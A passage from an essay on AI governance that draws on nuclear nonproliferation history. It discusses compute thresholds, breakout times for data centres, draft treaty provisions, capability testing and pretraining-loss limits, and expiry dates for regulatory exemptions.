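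At the same speed per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in twelve days. These are minimum times, because they assume that the operators have their data and software ready and that the chips work together at full efficiency, which so many chips would not. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, just as Iran's breakout time excluded the work of building a weapon. But American officials were worried when Iran's breakout time fell to a week or two, and a data centre could pass the proposed limit before an inspector could get there.

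The visibility of large chip sites helps with this problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, although groups of fewer than 100 might be very hard to find. Concentrating chips in known places would also make them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. The proposal relies on inspectors with continuing physical access until engineers develop reliable monitoring on the chips.

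Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would extend the breakout time to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but they decided against this so that people could keep using existing models. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran agreement made a similar compromise, but they also reduced the number of working centrifuges to obtain a year's warning. A data centre that keeps all its chips doesn't provide that much warning, so the safety of exempting it depends on inspectors noticing a change of use and their governments responding within days.

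### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and summarises the critics' objections. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies do most AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and AI develops quickly and unpredictably.

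AI's general-purpose nature is a strong argument against any list of subjects. The consultants could cover atomic energy in seven entries, and a tracer laboratory could not turn into an enrichment plant overnight, but a general AI model can move from pure mathematics to codebreaking at a user's request. This does not make nuclear history irrelevant, since reactors and enrichment plants also serve more than one purpose, but it does suggest that regulators should expect more trouble with AI than their predecessors had with reactors.

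Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This argument is persuasive for latency, a concept that applies to a data centre whether or not software resembles uranium. But Hatz selected works that already drew on nuclear history, so the review doesn't show how many specialists find the comparison helpful.

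"Chips for Peace", one of the works in the review, is a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as chips, to countries that stayed out. The proposal links sharing to control from the beginning, whereas the United States promised reactors before it knew how to inspect them. Members could withdraw access to a model running on their own computers, but chips sent abroad would give the recipient a lasting capability, as the CIRUS reactor did for India.

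Other authors in the review focus on hardware because it is easier to inspect than software. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker argues that this focus could reduce verification problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. Girish Sastry and colleagues support controls on computing hardware but acknowledge that chips emit no radiation by which they could be detected, and that released model weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

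### Treaties that try to stop the clock

Most draft treaties allow for thresholds to change. A 2023 proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, described by Scholefield and colleagues, would have governments meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. At Ho's tenfold rate, a threshold would become ten times too generous between yearly reviews, and about one and a half times between reviews two months apart.

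Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban research into making AI training more efficient. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. If the ban worked, thresholds in FLOP could stay accurate for much longer. But it would have to restrain a field in which the leading companies alone employ about 5,000 technical staff, and millions of other people have basic skills. The gentlemen's agreement on centrifuges covered far fewer specialists and still only delayed the technology's spread.

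The head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto that approval. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, including medical technology and self-driving cars, even if they exceeded the main limit. Either country could veto those exemptions too, but the article that creates them sets no date for renewing them.

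The proposed thresholds did not change between the November 2025 draft and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) the following May. MIRI imagined that one to two years would pass before such a treaty took effect. If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would achieve as much as a run of 10^26 FLOP at the start, about 25 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The treaty's safety margin might therefore be gone by the time it took effect.

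### Testing what a model can do

A limit on capability would not go out of date the way a limit on compute does, because a model made more capable by better methods would come closer to the limit. It would also avoid the weakness of rules based on purpose, which let India call its nuclear explosion peaceful. But developers find out what a model can do only after training it, which MIRI thinks might be too late.

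Pretraining loss may partly solve this problem, because developers can forecast it from smaller experiments. Pachocki proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the idea, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would automatically reflect better data and algorithms, at least in the first stage of training.

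But loss doesn't measure the effect of later training, which can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into later training. Mowshowitz adds that differences in training data and methods make it hard to compare companies.

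Direct tests of dangerous abilities cover the whole model, but their results depend on how questions are phrased, and testers cannot think of every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI safety institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. The tests are more useful for withdrawing an exemption than for granting a permanent one. If a small model passes a test that only the largest models used to pass, regulators have good reason to review the threshold, even if they cannot say exactly how dangerous the model is.

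### Expiry dates and automatic reviews

The nuclear suppliers began discussing new rules soon after India's test, but the old rules stayed in force while the suppliers disagreed. Even the quickest fix took them a year and a half to agree on. In that time, AI training would become about five times as efficient at the older rate and about thirty times as efficient at Ho's rate.

An automatic review, triggered by a test result or a measured gain in efficiency, would start the discussion promptly, but a reluctant government or company could still prolong it. If an exemption instead expired after two years unless regulators renewed it, those who wanted to keep it would have to produce current evidence that it was safe.

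The effect of an expiry date depends on which rule expires. The Iran agreement put expiry dates on its limits, so waiting would have favoured a larger enrichment industry. The 30-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft have the same fault. Renewal can also become a formality, as when the American consent to Japanese reprocessing continued automatically in 2018. An expiry date works best if the exemption ends unless the regulator renews it, and if the regulator has to test current models before deciding.

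Some harmless work would lose its exemption when regulators missed a deadline, but the people affected would have good reason to complain, as the company that wanted to sell more tritium compounds did. No company had a similar interest in asking governments to tighten a rule.
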